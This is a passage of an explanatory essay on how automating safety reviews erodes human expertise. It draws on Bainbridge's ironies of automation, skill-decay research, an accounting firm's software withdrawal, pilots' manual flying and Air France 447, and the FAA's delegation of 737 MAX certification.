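# Loss of human expertise when automated systems take over safety reviews

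## How automating a review can erode the skill of the reviewers

A safety review checks a product, design, medical image or piece of software for faults before they hurt anyone. Regulators, hospitals and companies have automated parts of this work, so their reviewers now do less of it. For example, a government engineer who reviews designs for passenger lifts might read about twenty files a week, of which eighteen are ordinary and two have something odd in them. If her office buys a program that approves the ordinary files, she keeps the two odd ones, and her manager also expects her to monitor the program's approvals. She would then read about a hundred files a year instead of about a thousand.

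When a program takes over the ordinary files in a review office, an engineer who used to review them may lose some of her skill because she practises it less. This is called deskilling. Newcomers used to learn the job on those files, so a colleague who joins after the program arrives may never acquire the skill, which is called never-skilling. Both show up in unaided performance, meaning how well a person does the task with the automated system switched off. The office as a whole can also lose institutional capacity, which is what it can competently review with its own staff, training pipeline, records and authority.

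This loss of skill matters mainly because the office usually still needs human checking. If the program fails or does not cover a design, the office's fallback is to have its engineers do the checking.

### Bainbridge's ironies of automation

The best-known account of why such a plan can fail is *Ironies of Automation* (Bainbridge, 1983), which concerns industrial plants. Bainbridge observed that designers of control systems tended to regard human operators as unreliable, so they automated as much of the operators' work as they could. This left operators with the tasks the designers had not worked out how to automate. In practice, they watched the automatic system and took over when something went wrong.

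Operators need skill to take over from an automated system, and they used to maintain that skill through the routine work the system now does. An experienced operator moves a process to a new setting smoothly and with few actions, while an inexperienced one overshoots and corrects, so the output swings around the target. Bainbridge argued that an experienced operator may become an inexperienced one after a long period of only watching. Operators' knowledge also fades, because people retrieve most easily what they use often. They build up a working knowledge of a plant by acting on it and seeing the result, so classroom teaching without practice does little to replace it. Operators have to take over when something has already gone wrong and the usual actions may not work, which requires more skill than an ordinary day does.

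Bainbridge thought it close to impossible for a person to monitor an automated process effectively. Laboratory studies of vigilance had shown that even highly motivated people cannot concentrate for more than about half an hour on a display where very little happens. Designers can add an alarm, but somebody then has to notice if it fails, and operators who are made to keep a log can write down numbers without taking them in. A harder problem is that the company installed the computer because it makes these decisions better or faster than a person, so the person cannot check each decision as it happens and can only judge whether the results look acceptable. Judging the results still requires knowing how the process should behave, which operators used to learn by running it.

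Bainbridge also pointed out that the first people to monitor an automated plant had once run it manually, and relied on skills that nobody could expect later operators to have. Her final irony was that the most successful systems, which rarely need a person to step in, may need the greatest investment in training.

Her paper is an argument supported by a handful of studies, and parts of it apply only when people must act quickly. A lift engineer isn't controlling a live process and can take another week over a difficult file. Her point that people keep knowledge by using it and by finding out whether they were right does apply to reviewing. Reviewers may get less of that feedback than plant operators, because an operator who makes a bad correction sees the output change, while an engineer who passes a bad design may hear nothing about it for years.

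### How fast unused skills fade

Bainbridge took it as known that unused skills deteriorate. *Factors That Influence Skill Decay and Retention* (Arthur, Bennett and colleagues, 1998) estimated how much by pooling 178 results from about fifty articles, with 8,719 participants in all. The typical experiment trained a group to some standard, tested it, and tested it again after a period without practice. The paper expressed each loss in standard deviations, a measure of how widely people's scores spread around the average. If scores follow a bell curve, a loss of one standard deviation means that after the gap, the average person performs like someone who was at the 16th percentile when training ended.

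Across all the results, the average loss was 0.95 standard deviations. Within a day of training, people had lost essentially nothing. After more than a year without practice, the loss was about 1.3 according to the paper's results table, although its abstract gives 1.4, and only three of the 178 results cover so long a gap. The losses did not rise steadily in between. They were 1.52 for gaps of one to two weeks and 0.65 for gaps of one to three months, probably because each group contained different experiments with different tasks. Longer gaps generally brought larger losses, but the figures do not provide a forgetting curve that a manager could apply to their own staff.

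Cognitive tasks, which involve problem solving and decisions, lost 1.15 standard deviations, compared with 0.75 for physical tasks. The loss was 1.00 where the experimenters scored accuracy and 0.32 where they scored speed. Tasks with a fixed sequence of steps, such as preflight checks, lost 0.71, while open-ended tasks such as problem solving lost 1.04, although the researchers had predicted the opposite. A safety review is mostly cognitive, often open-ended, and worth doing only if it is accurate, so all three comparisons place it among the tasks that lose more. A reviewer who is out of practice may work through files almost as fast as before but miss more problems, and supervisors may overlook this because most offices measure speed.

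These experiments differ from the lift engineer's situation, so the engineer's skill could decline faster or slower than they suggest. Laboratory studies supplied 88% of the results, and the participants had recently learned the task and then stopped altogether, whereas the engineer has years of experience and still reads two files a week. Later work has reduced some of the uncertainty. *Procedural Skill Retention and Decay* (2025), a meta-analysis of 1,344 results from 457 reports, estimates that people lose half of what they gained in training after about 6.5 months without use when measured by accuracy, and after about 13 months when measured by speed. It covers skills with a physical component, so it does not measure review judgement, but as in the older review, accuracy declines sooner than speed. Decay looks milder in *Factors Influencing Knowledge and Skill Decay in Organizational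 Training*, which pooled 111 results from research relevant to workplaces and found an average loss of 0.38 standard deviations, with no clear linear relation to the length of the gap. These studies do not show how quickly an experienced specialist declines on a tenth of the former workload, but they make it reasonable to expect some loss of accuracy over months or a few years.

### Three problems that look alike

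Suppose the program approves a lift with an undersized brake, and the engineer watching does not object. She may have lost the ability to recognise an undersized brake, which is deskilling. Or she may still have that ability but have gone along with the program anyway, which is automation bias, the tendency to follow an automated system's advice when it is wrong or to miss what it fails to flag. Or she may know brakes well but have lost track of the details of this file, such as which checks the program had already run or which version of the drawings it had used. In that case she lacks what psychologists call situation awareness, a grasp of what is currently going on.

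Research on automation bias attributes much of it to attention. *Complacency and Bias in Human Use of Automation* (Parasuraman and Manzey, 2010) reviewed the experiments and concluded that people become complacent about an automated task when manual tasks compete with it for their attention. This can happen to a fully competent reviewer with a heavy workload. In *Complacency and Automation Bias in the Use of Imperfect Automation*, Wickens, Clegg and colleagues distinguished between systems giving wrong advice and giving none, and studied how people responded the first time either failure followed a long run of correct advice. That first failure matters to a safety office because its reviewers will by then have good reason to trust the system.

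People can lose situation awareness much sooner than they lose skill. In *The Out-of-the-Loop Performance Problem and Level of Control in Automation*, Endsley and Kiris (1995) automated a navigation task with an expert system, a program that applies specialists' rules, and then had the system fail. Low situation awareness was associated with slower decisions after the failure. The amount of control people had kept over the task made a large difference. They thought the most likely cause of the low awareness was the shift from actively working through information to passively receiving it. Someone in that position may still have the skill and lack only knowledge of the current situation.

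An office can tell these problems apart by planting known faults, called seeded errors, in real or realistic work and testing whether the same reviewer finds them under different conditions.

| Problem | New file, system off | New file, system on and wrong | System fails partway through a file |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deskilling | Misses the fault | Misses the fault | Misses it, even with time to catch up |
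| Automation bias | Finds the fault | Misses the fault | Finds it once the advice stops |
| Lost situation awareness | Finds the fault | May find it, if she works through the file herself | Slow or wrong at first, sound after time to catch up |

Real reviewers will often show a mixture of these patterns. A poor score with the system off is evidence of deskilling only if the same person, or a similar group, used to score better. Without an earlier score, the reviewer could equally have never learned the skill (never-skilling) or never been much good at the job. The testers should look separately at the first few files and the later ones, because a reviewer who is back to her old standard by the tenth file was only out of practice, which an office can plan for. Few organisations took a baseline before they automated. The research on colonoscopy is unusual because it has one, and it found that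 doctors working without AI detected fewer growths after AI had become routine than they had before.

### From one reviewer to the whole office

Tests of this kind measure individuals, but an office can lose its checking ability without any individual forgetting anything. Suppose the lift office employs twelve engineers, who together read 240 files a week. The program takes over 216 of these and leaves 24. Even if each remaining file needs a full day, five engineers can handle them. The office can shrink without dismissing anyone by leaving posts empty as people retire, and the first to retire are those who learned the work before the program came. It also hires fewer trainees, who start on the odd files without having seen the hundreds of ordinary ones that would show them what makes a file odd. After ten years, the average skill in the office may have dropped a lot, even though every engineer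 who stayed performs as well as before. A study that tests the same people before and after automation would miss this decline.

Automating reviews can also weaken an office's training and authority, and this loss is easy to overlook. A training course needs experienced teachers and worked cases. When engineers approved routine files, they wrote down their reasons, which newcomers could read, but a program may store little more than a result. The office's authority also depends on its competence. An engineer who rejects a manufacturer's design must be able to defend her reasons to the manufacturer's specialists, and her superiors must be confident enough to back her. If nobody in the office can check the program's judgement independently, an objection to it will carry little weight. A rusty engineer can practise, but an office that has lost its teachers must first find or train new ones,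 so it takes longer to recover.

### An accounting firm that withdrew its software

*The Vicious Circles of Skill Erosion* (Rinta-Kahila, Penttinen and colleagues, 2023) traces an accounting firm in Northern Europe from automation, through the removal of the software, to partial recovery. Organisations seldom remove such software once they have it. The firm, which the paper calls AccComp, had nearly 1,000 employees. The harm was errors in clients' balance sheets rather than a safety failure, but the accountants, like many safety reviewers, were legally responsible for reports that software had produced.

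The work was fixed asset management, which means tracking how buildings, machines and vehicles lose value over time. In AccComp's country, the depreciation in a company's accounts can differ from the depreciation in its tax return, and the difference builds up from year to year. If nobody adjusts for it, the mismatch is hard to trace. The tax rules give little practical guidance, so accountants learned the work by doing it. In 2008 the firm brought in a specialised program, which the researchers call FAMSyst. The accountants entered purchase prices and chose a depreciation method. FAMSyst calculated the rest, produced a report laid out like the official tax form, and supplied answers to questions the tax office might ask. Its vendor updated it when the law changed.

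For seven years nobody noticed a loss of skill, mainly because the program worked. Queries from the tax office, once a routine part of the job, dwindled. FAMSyst could display the logic behind its figures, but the accountants rarely used that function, and one of them recalled pasting its suggested answers straight into her replies to the tax office. AccComp's managers had seen some danger in this and appointed one accountant as "key user", who went to outside training and then taught the others. They only encouraged the rest to attend, and never assessed what they knew. Rinta-Kahila and colleagues describe a loop in which relying on the program made the work lighter, success made people complacent, complacent people paid less attention to the task, and the task became harder to do without the program as their skill declined. Managers went through a second loop, in which they saw better efficiency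 and no ill effects, and so had no business reason to enforce the training.

In 2015 the managers dropped FAMSyst because they wanted one standard system across the firm. The system they chose had no functions specific to fixed assets, and they did not fully realise how much the accountants depended on the old program. The work went back to spreadsheets, and the key user, displeased with the decision, soon left. Some months later the tax office and clients began asking about mismatches in the balance sheets. Nobody had allocated the depreciation differences, a step FAMSyst had always done automatically. "We kind of didn't even know," said an accountant whom the researchers call Amy. AccComp had to call in consultants from FAMSyst's vendor to trace the error. The accountants then retaught themselves the work from old client records, the program's manual and the tax law, and the managers made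 training compulsory. By the middle of 2017 the accountants' skill was clearly improving.

The evidence comes from 25 interviews with 16 people, which began only after FAMSyst was withdrawn, and only four of the firm's employees in the final sample had lost skill themselves. Nobody tested them in 2008 or 2015, so the size of the loss is unknown. Some of the trouble must have come from switching to spreadsheets, which are slower than a dedicated program for anybody. The missing depreciation entries are firmer evidence because outsiders found the mismatches, but they do not point only to deskilling. Amy and her colleague Mary had joined around the time FAMSyst arrived, and their difficulty came largely from never having learned the finer points of the work. Sue is a clearer example of deskilling. She had fifteen years at the firm and long experience of fixed assets, but she told the researchers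 she felt uncertain how to carry out the task once the automation had gone. The firm's own loss is the easiest to see, because much of its remaining expertise left with one employee and it had to buy the rest back from a supplier.

### When a lost skill does no harm

People have always given up skills that tools made unnecessary, and mostly they were right to. Rinta-Kahila and colleagues accept this. They point out that a driver with an automatic gearbox need not be good at changing gear, and that keeping up an obsolete skill takes time away from learning a useful one. The case for giving up a skill is stronger when the machine does the job better. If the lift program finds more faults than the engineers ever did, then while it is working, passengers are safer and the engineers' weaker unaided performance does no harm. Having people repeat the machine's work is not obviously an improvement.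 Bainbridge cites an experiment in which computer assistance made results worse, because the operators still made the decisions themselves and also had to check the computer.

A reviewer's lower score with the system off is evidence of harm only if somebody still relies on the skill. Penttinen argues in *Technology-induced erosion of skills* that the loss is a problem where workers still answer for tasks that they do not understand well enough to respond when the automation fails. By that standard, AccComp had a problem well before 2015, because its accountants were signing off figures they could not have explained.

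It can be hard to tell whether anyone still relies on a skill, and the people who benefit from giving it up are not the best judges. The lift office relies on its engineers openly when it names them as the fallback, and less openly when it asks them to countersign the program's approvals or decide whether the next version is fit to buy. The answer can also change. In 2014 an accountant at AccComp could have called manual depreciation work obsolete, and few colleagues would have disagreed, but a year later a decision about computer systems made it necessary again. An organisation that still needs the skill has to pay for practice that the daily work no longer provides. It could set a practice minimum, which is a rule that a person must do a set amount of a task in a set period to stay qualified, or keep a reserve of people who go on doing the work by hand.

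## Airline pilots: manual flying after the autopilot

Automation flies most of a modern airline flight, so pilots seldom fly by hand. But the automation can disconnect when it loses the measurements it needs, and airlines then rely on the pilots to take over. The pilots may be out of practice, as Bainbridge warned of plant operators.

Aviation has the longest record of what happens to skill under automation, because airlines regularly test pilots in simulators and researchers have measured pilots' unaided performance for decades. Pilots differ from safety reviewers in that they control a moving aircraft and may have only seconds to act. But part of their job resembles reviewing, since they have to notice when an instrument is wrong, compare it with others and work out the cause.

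### What the automation took over

Pilots once had to read their instruments continuously, decide how to move the controls, and move them. In a modern cockpit, the autopilot moves the controls and the autothrottle sets the engine power. The flight director calculates which way to steer and shows the result as bars on the pilot's display. A pilot who switches off the autopilot and follows the bars is flying by hand, but the flight director still calculates which way to steer. Flying on "raw data" means switching off the flight director too and working from the basic instruments.

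Other systems automated much of the mental work of flying. Before departure, pilots enter the whole route into a flight management computer, which then tracks the aircraft's position and steers towards each new point. An alerting system monitors the instruments, identifies failures and recommends responses. Casner, Geven and colleagues (2014) explain in *The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit* that airlines expect crews to monitor these systems closely. When the computer calculates where to start descending, for example, the pilots should make their own rough calculation. They must also take control if the automation disconnects. Many airlines let pilots switch it off occasionally for practice.

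### Hand-flying in the simulator

*The Loss of Manual Flying Skills in Pilots of Highly Automated Airliners* (Ebbatson, 2009) describes the landing of an Airbus A321 returning to East Midlands airport in England, and mentions many similar ones. The crew chose to fly the approach by hand in fairly good weather. They had not selected the right mode on the flight director, so the aircraft ended up slightly too high, and they switched the flight director off and continued on raw instrument data. They had enough distance left to correct the error, but the pilot let the speed fall too far and the tail struck the runway. British investigators found nothing wrong with the aircraft and judged the pilot's manual flying inadequate. Such accidents don't establish whether the pilots used to fly better, or how common the weakness is among pilots who never have an accident.

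Ebbatson tested a sample of airline pilots in a simulator. They flew an exercise by hand that included level flight, an instrument approach (a descent to the runway along radio beams) and a missed approach, in which the pilot abandons the landing and climbs away. An examiner rated a significant proportion of the pilots as poor. Recent hand-flying influenced performance, but longer-term manual experience did not have the same effect. Recent practice affected how well pilots held their airspeed, which matters because poor speed control had contributed to many accidents involving weak manual flying. Ebbatson and his colleagues published the link with recent experience in a 2010 journal article.

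Pilots who are good at hand-flying may choose to do more of it, which could also explain why recent practice goes with good flying. One way to avoid this problem is to compare pilots whose schedules give them different amounts of practice. Haslbeck, Kirchner and colleagues did this at a major European airline in *A Flight Simulator Study to Evaluate Manual Flying Skills of Airline Pilots*. They selected pilots at random, because skilled pilots are more likely to volunteer for such a test. The 27 long-haul captains averaged about 15,000 flying hours but only 3.4 landings in the past 30 days. The 30 short-haul first officers (copilots) averaged about 3,400 hours and 16.6 landings in the same period.

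During a simulated approach to Munich, the researchers disabled the autopilot and had the pilots land on raw data. Seven of the 27 captains (26%) strayed further from the ideal path than licensing standards allow, compared with two of the 30 first officers (7%). But lack of practice was not the only possible cause, because the captains were also twenty years older on average, had finished flight school much earlier, and flew a far heavier aircraft.

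In *Flying the Needles* (2016), Haslbeck and Hoermann compared how recent practice, time since flight school and total flying experience relate to manual flying performance. They tested 126 randomly selected airline pilots, made up of captains and first officers from both long-haul and short-haul fleets, so they could compare long-haul captains with short-haul captains rather than with much younger first officers. Fleet predicted performance better than anything else they examined, and long-haul pilots did worse. They concluded that recent practice was a significantly stronger predictor than time since flight school or total flying experience.

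These results make deskilling a likely explanation but do not measure it directly, because the researchers compared different pilots at one time, not the same pilots before and after a period of automated flying. The results also do not isolate the effect of automation. Long-haul pilots get little practice partly because the autopilot flies the cruise and partly because long flights involve few landings. Without an autopilot, they would spend many more hours at the controls but make just as few landings.

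Pilots may not notice their own decline. In *Diminishing Skills?*, Gillen (2010) had 30 airline pilots fly five basic manoeuvres without automation and found their performance below the standard for a US airline pilot's licence. According to Haslbeck and colleagues, who reviewed this work, the pilots had rated their skills higher than the simulator results justified. Pilots whose airline asks whether they are still competent may therefore wrongly say yes.

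### The thinking that manual flight requires

A pilot flying by hand also has to navigate and recognise failures. Casner and colleagues tested these abilities separately from control of the aircraft, using 16 US airline pilots in a Boeing 747-400 simulator at NASA. The pilots averaged about 17,800 flying hours, and all had trained on raw data early in their careers, but only two said they still practised it at least sometimes. None practised navigating by radio beacons, the method pilots used before flight management computers. A copilot working with the researchers carried out orders but did not point out mistakes.

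| Task | Automation switched off | Significant errors |
|---|---|---|
| Holding the assigned course on arrival | Autopilot and flight director | 1 of 48 assignments |
| Holding the assigned altitude on arrival | Autopilot and flight director | 5 of 48 assignments |
| Tuning a radio beacon and setting a course to it | Flight management computer | 1 of 16 pilots |
| Setting the final approach course | Flight management computer | 4 of 16 pilots |
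| Finding the point at which to start a missed approach | Flight management computer | 7 of 16 pilots |
| Flying the published heading for the missed approach | Flight management computer | 6 of 16 pilots |
| Avoiding a stall warning while all airspeed readings are false | Alerts for instrument failures | 15 of 16 pilots |

The pilots' control of the aircraft was mostly intact, with some rustiness. They did better with less automation in one phase, the missed approach. There they missed 12 of 32 speed assignments when they followed the flight director, but only 2 of 32 when they flew on raw data. An error made with part of the automation running may therefore come from mixing manual and automatic control, so it is poor evidence that a pilot has forgotten how to fly.

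The pilots had more serious trouble with navigation. Nearly all of them could still operate the radio equipment, but they struggled to keep track of where they were and what had to happen next. Four read an altitude aloud from the chart and then failed to descend to it, and three went below the minimum altitude for the approach. Only one pilot completed the whole sequence without a significant navigation error. Casner told Inside Science that building and updating a picture of the aircraft's position is "flat-out intellectual work".

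The researchers also secretly disabled the alerts and then made instruments fail. Almost every pilot noticed that something was wrong, but many did not investigate properly. When one altimeter gave a false reading, five pilots did not check the others, and all five strayed from their assigned altitude. When the researchers falsified every airspeed reading, 15 pilots set off the warning for an approaching stall, in which the wings meet the air at too steep an angle and lose much of their lift. Half the pilots had no more than two warnings before they resolved the problem, and the others had four to thirteen. Pilots who said they practised puzzling instrument readings in training did no better. The researchers suggested airlines may practise only a few familiar failures.

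The results agree with those of Arthur and colleagues, who found larger losses in cognitive tasks than in physical ones. They also bear on whether pilots can maintain a skill by monitoring. About every two minutes, an experimenter asked the pilots what they were thinking about. When the flight management computer was navigating, they were thinking about something other than the flight 20% of the time, compared with 5% when they navigated themselves. Pilots whose minds wandered more made more navigation errors and set off more stall warnings. Mind wandering accounted for roughly 30% of the variation in navigation errors between pilots.

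Casner and colleagues think that pilots who follow the automation closely may keep their skills, while those who stop paying attention lose them. That is plausible, but the correlation comes from only 16 people, and some pilots might be less attentive with or without the automation. The study also had no earlier scores to show that anyone had declined. The researchers warned that their reassuring result for manual control depends on pilots having first learned it thoroughly. If airlines shorten that training because the autopilot does the work, new pilots could fail to acquire the skill at all, a problem called never-skilling.

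### The last minutes of Air France 447

On 1 June 2009 an Air France Airbus A330 crashed into the Atlantic on its way from Rio de Janeiro to Paris, killing all 228 people on board. Search teams recovered the flight recorders almost two years later. The BEA, France's civil aviation safety investigation authority, used the recordings to reconstruct the flight in its *Final Report On the accident on 1st June 2009* (2012).

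The aircraft was cruising at about 35,000 feet at night. The captain had left the cockpit to rest, leaving two copilots. The pilot at the controls was 32 and had 2,936 flying hours, while his colleague was 37 and had 6,547. At 2:10:05 universal time, the autopilot disconnected, and then so did the automatic control of engine power. Ice crystals had probably blocked the pitot probes, the tubes an aircraft uses to measure its airspeed. The flight computers also switched to a backup mode that lacked the usual protection against stalling.

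The aircraft began to roll to the right. The pilot flying moved the stick left and right almost as far as it would go and pulled the nose up. The aircraft climbed at up to 7,000 feet a minute and lost speed. His colleague noticed the climb and told him several times to descend. The pilot flying lowered the nose somewhat, but not enough to stop the climb. At 2:10:51 the stall warning began to sound continuously. He applied full thrust and kept pulling the nose up, although he needed to push it down to recover. The aircraft reached about 38,000 feet and then began to fall.

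The captain returned about a minute and a half after the autopilot disconnected. By then the aircraft was falling at roughly 10,000 feet a minute with its nose still raised. Around the same time, the stall warning stopped after sounding for 54 seconds. The computers were discarding the angle measurements that trigger it because the measured speed had dropped below 60 knots. When the pilot later pushed the nose down, the measurements became valid again and the warning returned, so the correct action seemed to make things worse. Nobody in the cockpit identified the stall. The aircraft hit the sea at 2:14:28, less than four and a half minutes after the autopilot disconnected.

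The instrument failure that started this sequence was brief. The left display showed the wrong airspeed for 29 seconds, and the right display for at most 61 seconds. Even in the backup mode, the aircraft would have stayed close to level flight, and the pilot needed to make only moderate movements, mainly to keep the wings level.

### Deskilling and the other explanations for the crash

Air France 447 is closer to a case of never-skilling than of deskilling, although people often cite it as an example of pilots who had forgotten how to fly. The BEA found that neither copilot had trained in manual flying at high altitude. Their stall training consisted of basic flight training and one or two simulator sessions when they qualified on a smaller Airbus. Those sessions took place at around 10,000 feet, where the aircraft has a much larger margin before it stalls, and the trainees knew the warning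 was coming and had prepared their response. They could not learn high-altitude handling on the job either, because the autopilot flew the cruise.

Both copilots had practised the procedure for unreliable airspeed in a simulator, the pilot flying four months before the accident and his colleague about six. On the night of the accident, they noticed that they had lost their speed readings but did not connect this with the procedure. The BEA's explanation was that the speed readings in the exercise had disagreed without setting off any failure messages, whereas the accident produced a stream of messages, none of which identified the airspeed as unreliable. The copilots may also have forgotten some of the procedure.

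The captain is a more plausible example of deskilling. He did a simulator exercise on stalls at about 33,000 feet when he qualified on the Airbus A300 in 1990, yet he did not recognise the stall in 2009. He may have lost that knowledge over nineteen years. But he also came back to a cockpit full of alarms, where the stall warning kept stopping and starting and two colleagues could not tell him clearly what had happened. Even a pilot who still had the skill could have lacked the situation awareness to recognise the stall.

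Surprise made the crew's task harder. The investigators thought that shock when the autopilot disconnected made the pilot's first sharp pull on the stick fairly easy to understand, but it did not explain why he kept pulling. They listed several possible reasons, including his attention to the roll, the turbulence, and an earlier wish to climb above the cloud. He may also have believed that the aircraft was flying too fast. The training material wrongly linked the shaking of an approaching stall with excessive speed, and a message on the display gave a maximum speed but no minimum.

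The displays may have encouraged the pilot to pull up. The flight director's bars disappeared when the readings failed and then reappeared, at times indicating that he should raise the nose. The investigators thought he probably tried to follow them. If so, automation bias contributed to the accident. An alarm for leaving the assigned altitude also sounded for 34 of the 46 seconds between the autopilot's disconnection and the continuous stall warning, and may have made the stall warning harder to take in.

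The BEA compared the Air France 447 crew with others who had lost their speed readings while cruising. Those crews had also tended to dismiss the stall warning as false and had not carried out the emergency manoeuvre for unreliable airspeed, but they had stayed close to their flight paths, whereas Air France 447 made a long, steep climb. Qualified pilots commonly failed to recognise the problem, which suggests a weakness in training and cockpit design. In the experiment by Casner and colleagues, 14 of 16 pilots lowered the nose when they first got a stall warning with false airspeed readings. They knew they were in a test, however, so their response does not show how they would have reacted during a real night flight.

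According to the BEA, an internal Air France safety review had also found that the flying ability of long-haul pilots and of pilots trained from scratch for the airline was "sometimes poor". This finding gives some support to the deskilling explanation, but it groups pilots who may have lost a skill with pilots who may never have acquired it.

In May 2026 a French appeal court convicted Air France and Airbus of involuntary manslaughter over the 2009 Paris-Rio crash, reversing a 2023 acquittal (AFP, *Air France, Airbus Convicted Of Manslaughter In 2009 Paris-Rio Crash*, 2026). The presiding judge said the lower court had ignored the chain of causes behind the pilots' actions. Prosecutors had argued that Airbus underestimated the danger of certain equipment failures and that Air France trained its crews inadequately (dpa-AFX, *French Court Rules Air France And Airbus Guilty In 2009 Plane Crash*,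 2026). Both companies said they would appeal. The ruling concerns legal responsibility and does not settle whether the pilots had lost a skill. The investigators' evidence more strongly suggests that the airline had not taught a skill it needed its pilots to have.

### Regulators asked for practice but could not measure it

The BEA recommended that EASA, the European aviation safety agency, require regular exercises in flying by hand close to a stall and recovering from one, including at high altitude. *Maintaining Human Verification Capacity under Automation* (Gan and Gan, 2026) summarises a safety alert on manual flying that the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) issued in 2013. The FAA cited an increase in manual handling errors and warned that continuous use of automation does not reinforce manual skills. It encouraged airlines to include hand-flying in both training and everyday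 flights, but did not require them to.

Later that year a joint government and industry working group recommended that airlines give pilots opportunities to practise manual flight. Newton (2013), in *Reliance on autopilot is now the biggest threat to flight safety*, cited the Wall Street Journal's account of a draft of the group's report. According to that account, some pilots lacked the knowledge or skill to control their aircraft properly, particularly in unusual situations, and some had not kept up with changing cockpit technology.

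Gan and Gan recount a 2016 audit of the FAA's oversight by the US Department of Transportation's Inspector General. It found that the FAA had no process for ensuring that pilots trained to use and monitor automation also stayed proficient in manual flying. The agency was also poorly placed to determine how often pilots flew by hand, although it had encouraged more practice three years earlier.

US rules require airline pilots to have made a few recent takeoffs and landings, but these are a poor substitute for a record of manual flying. A pilot can meet such a requirement without ever having flown by hand at cruising altitude. The BEA noted that the more experienced copilot on Air France 447 had flown the outward leg to Rio to keep his recent experience up to date. That leg gave him no practice for the emergency on the return flight.

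Inspections can also miss weaknesses in crews. The French aviation authority carried out about 80 inspections a year at Air France, which operated 350,000 flights. Before the accident, the authority had made no specific comments to the airline about crew weaknesses based on its in-flight inspections, although the airline's own review found several. The BEA explained that crews know what inspectors expect and can usually avoid showing poor habits during a check. A planned check flight is also unlikely to reproduce the surprise of a real failure.

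Pilots were still reporting obstacles to practice in late 2025. *Global Survey Reveals Manual Flight Skills Crisis* (2025), from the aviation training publisher Halldale, describes a survey in which pilots said they avoided hand-flying because it might trigger an alert in their airline's flight-data monitoring, which checks recorded data for unsafe flying. Most participants also thought simulator training alone was not enough. A survey of opinions cannot show how much skill pilots have lost, but the incentive it describes makes sense. Someone practising a rusty skill will fly less precisely than the autopilot, so a monitoring system that flags every deviation as a problem discourages the practice that would reduce deviations. The article also mentions an analysis at one large airline, where 30% of pilots made excessive, repeated rudder movements after disconnecting the autopilot on approach.

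Plans for smaller crews, such as one pilot on board and another on the ground, would make each pilot's unaided performance more important. Air France 447 gives reasons for caution, because the second copilot noticed the climb when the pilot flying was not correcting it. The BEA considered his instructions imprecise but sufficient to manage the flight path for a short time. A pilot alone in the cockpit would not have had that help beside him. However, the two copilots never agreed on a plan, and the second one's hesitant reading of the failure messages may have distracted the first. A second person provides a useful check only if the two can work together under pressure, and the airline had not trained these copilots to do that with one of them standing in for the captain.

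### Safer flights with less skilled pilots

According to Newton, the working group's draft acknowledged that automation had made airline travel much safer. Flying can become safer overall even as pilots lose manual skill, because automation prevents errors on ordinary flights, while weaker manual skill causes harm only on the few flights where pilots have to take over.

Suppose, to use invented figures, that hand-flown airliners crash four times per million flights. Airlines then introduce automation that is safe while it works but disconnects on one flight in 10,000, so crews must take over 100 times per million flights. If well-practised crews crash in one of every 200 takeovers, there will be 0.5 crashes per million flights. If crews lose practice and crash in one of every 100, there will be one crash per million. Crews are then twice as likely to crash when they take over, but the overall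 crash rate is still a quarter of what it was before automation.

This is a good argument against returning to hand-flying on every flight, but a weak one against keeping pilots in practice. In the example, practice would prevent half of the remaining crashes. Airlines can also improve their equipment so that pilots have to take over less often. Air France had begun replacing its pitot probes with a newer model, and the first modified aircraft was ready two days before the accident.

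Even with better equipment, pilots sometimes have to take over from the autopilot, and an airline needs to know whether they can manage it. Before the Air France 447 accident, the airline, Airbus and the regulators knew that ice could block the airspeed probes. The BEA found that they considered the risk under control partly because there was a procedure for unreliable airspeed. Pilots in earlier incidents had repeatedly failed to apply that procedure, but the people relying on it had not learned this from the incident reporting system.

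## Aircraft certification: what the US regulator lost by delegating reviews

The FAA let Boeing's own employees check much of the 737 MAX's design on its behalf. In this arrangement, called delegation, a regulator hands a review to another party, often the company under review, but keeps formal responsibility for it. Delegating reviews to people can affect a regulator in much the same way as automating them, because the regulator's engineers remain answerable for a review but no longer do most of it.

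Two Boeing 737 MAX crashes killed 346 people. Lion Air flight 610 fell into the Java Sea in October 2018, and Ethiopian Airlines flight 302 crashed shortly after leaving Addis Ababa in March 2019. Investigators suspected that flight-control software called MCAS had pushed the nose of each aircraft down because a single faulty sensor wrongly indicated a stall, according to DW's *Boeing and FAA at fault over 737 MAX certification*. The FAA had approved the design in March 2017, and several inquiries later examined why it had not caught the danger.

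### How the FAA approves an aircraft

US airliners need three kinds of approval, which the aviation blog View from the Wing describes in *FAA Gives Boeing Back The Power To Declare New 737 MAX*. A type certificate confirms that the design meets the regulations, a production certificate confirms that the manufacturer can build it repeatedly, and an airworthiness certificate confirms that an individual aircraft matches the design and is safe to fly. The review of MCAS was part of type certification.

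To get a type certificate, the manufacturer writes certification plans explaining how it will show that the design meets each rule, and then supplies analyses and test results. If a feature is unusual, the manufacturer and the FAA settle how to treat it in a document called an issue paper. Someone acting for the FAA then examines the evidence and makes a "finding of compliance". For a flight-control system, the evidence includes a safety assessment, which lists the ways the system can fail, classifies each failure by the harm it could do, and shows that the dangerous ones are unlikely enough.

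To certify the 737 MAX, Boeing applied to amend the 737's 1967 certificate instead of seeking a new one. In such cases the FAA reviews only the changes and whatever they affect. The most detailed technical account of this process is *Boeing 737 MAX Flight Control System* (2019), by the Joint Authorities Technical Review (JATR), a team from the FAA, NASA and nine other aviation authorities. JATR found that the FAA and Boeing had followed the rule for amended designs, but that the rule did not require them to analyse how all the changes interacted across the whole aircraft.

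### Who decides, who signs and what the FAA still sees

The FAA has relied on delegation for more than fifty years. It created its current system, Organization Designation Authorization (ODA), in 2005 and fully implemented it in 2009. Under ODA, the FAA authorises a company to run a unit of its own employees who act for the FAA. Boeing pays its delegates, but in that role they represent the government. The FAA intended to delegate well-understood, low-risk designs and keep novel or safety-critical ones for its own engineers, according to *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020), a report by the Democratic staff of the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure.

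The FAA decides which tasks to delegate. For a delegated task, a Boeing delegate examines the evidence and signs the finding of compliance. For a task the FAA keeps, a delegate can usually recommend approval, but an FAA engineer has to grant it. The FAA is then supposed to review the delegates' work, concentrating on the riskiest parts, before it issues the certificate. How much FAA engineers know about a delegated task therefore depends on what they ask to see and what Boeing sends them.

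Boeing's internal procedures made it harder for delegates and FAA engineers to talk. JATR found that delegates had to try to resolve questions inside the company first. They could contact FAA engineers directly only to understand a method of compliance that the FAA had already documented, and then had to give the Boeing unit a summary of the conversation. The team thought these procedures might keep delegates from raising concerns freely.

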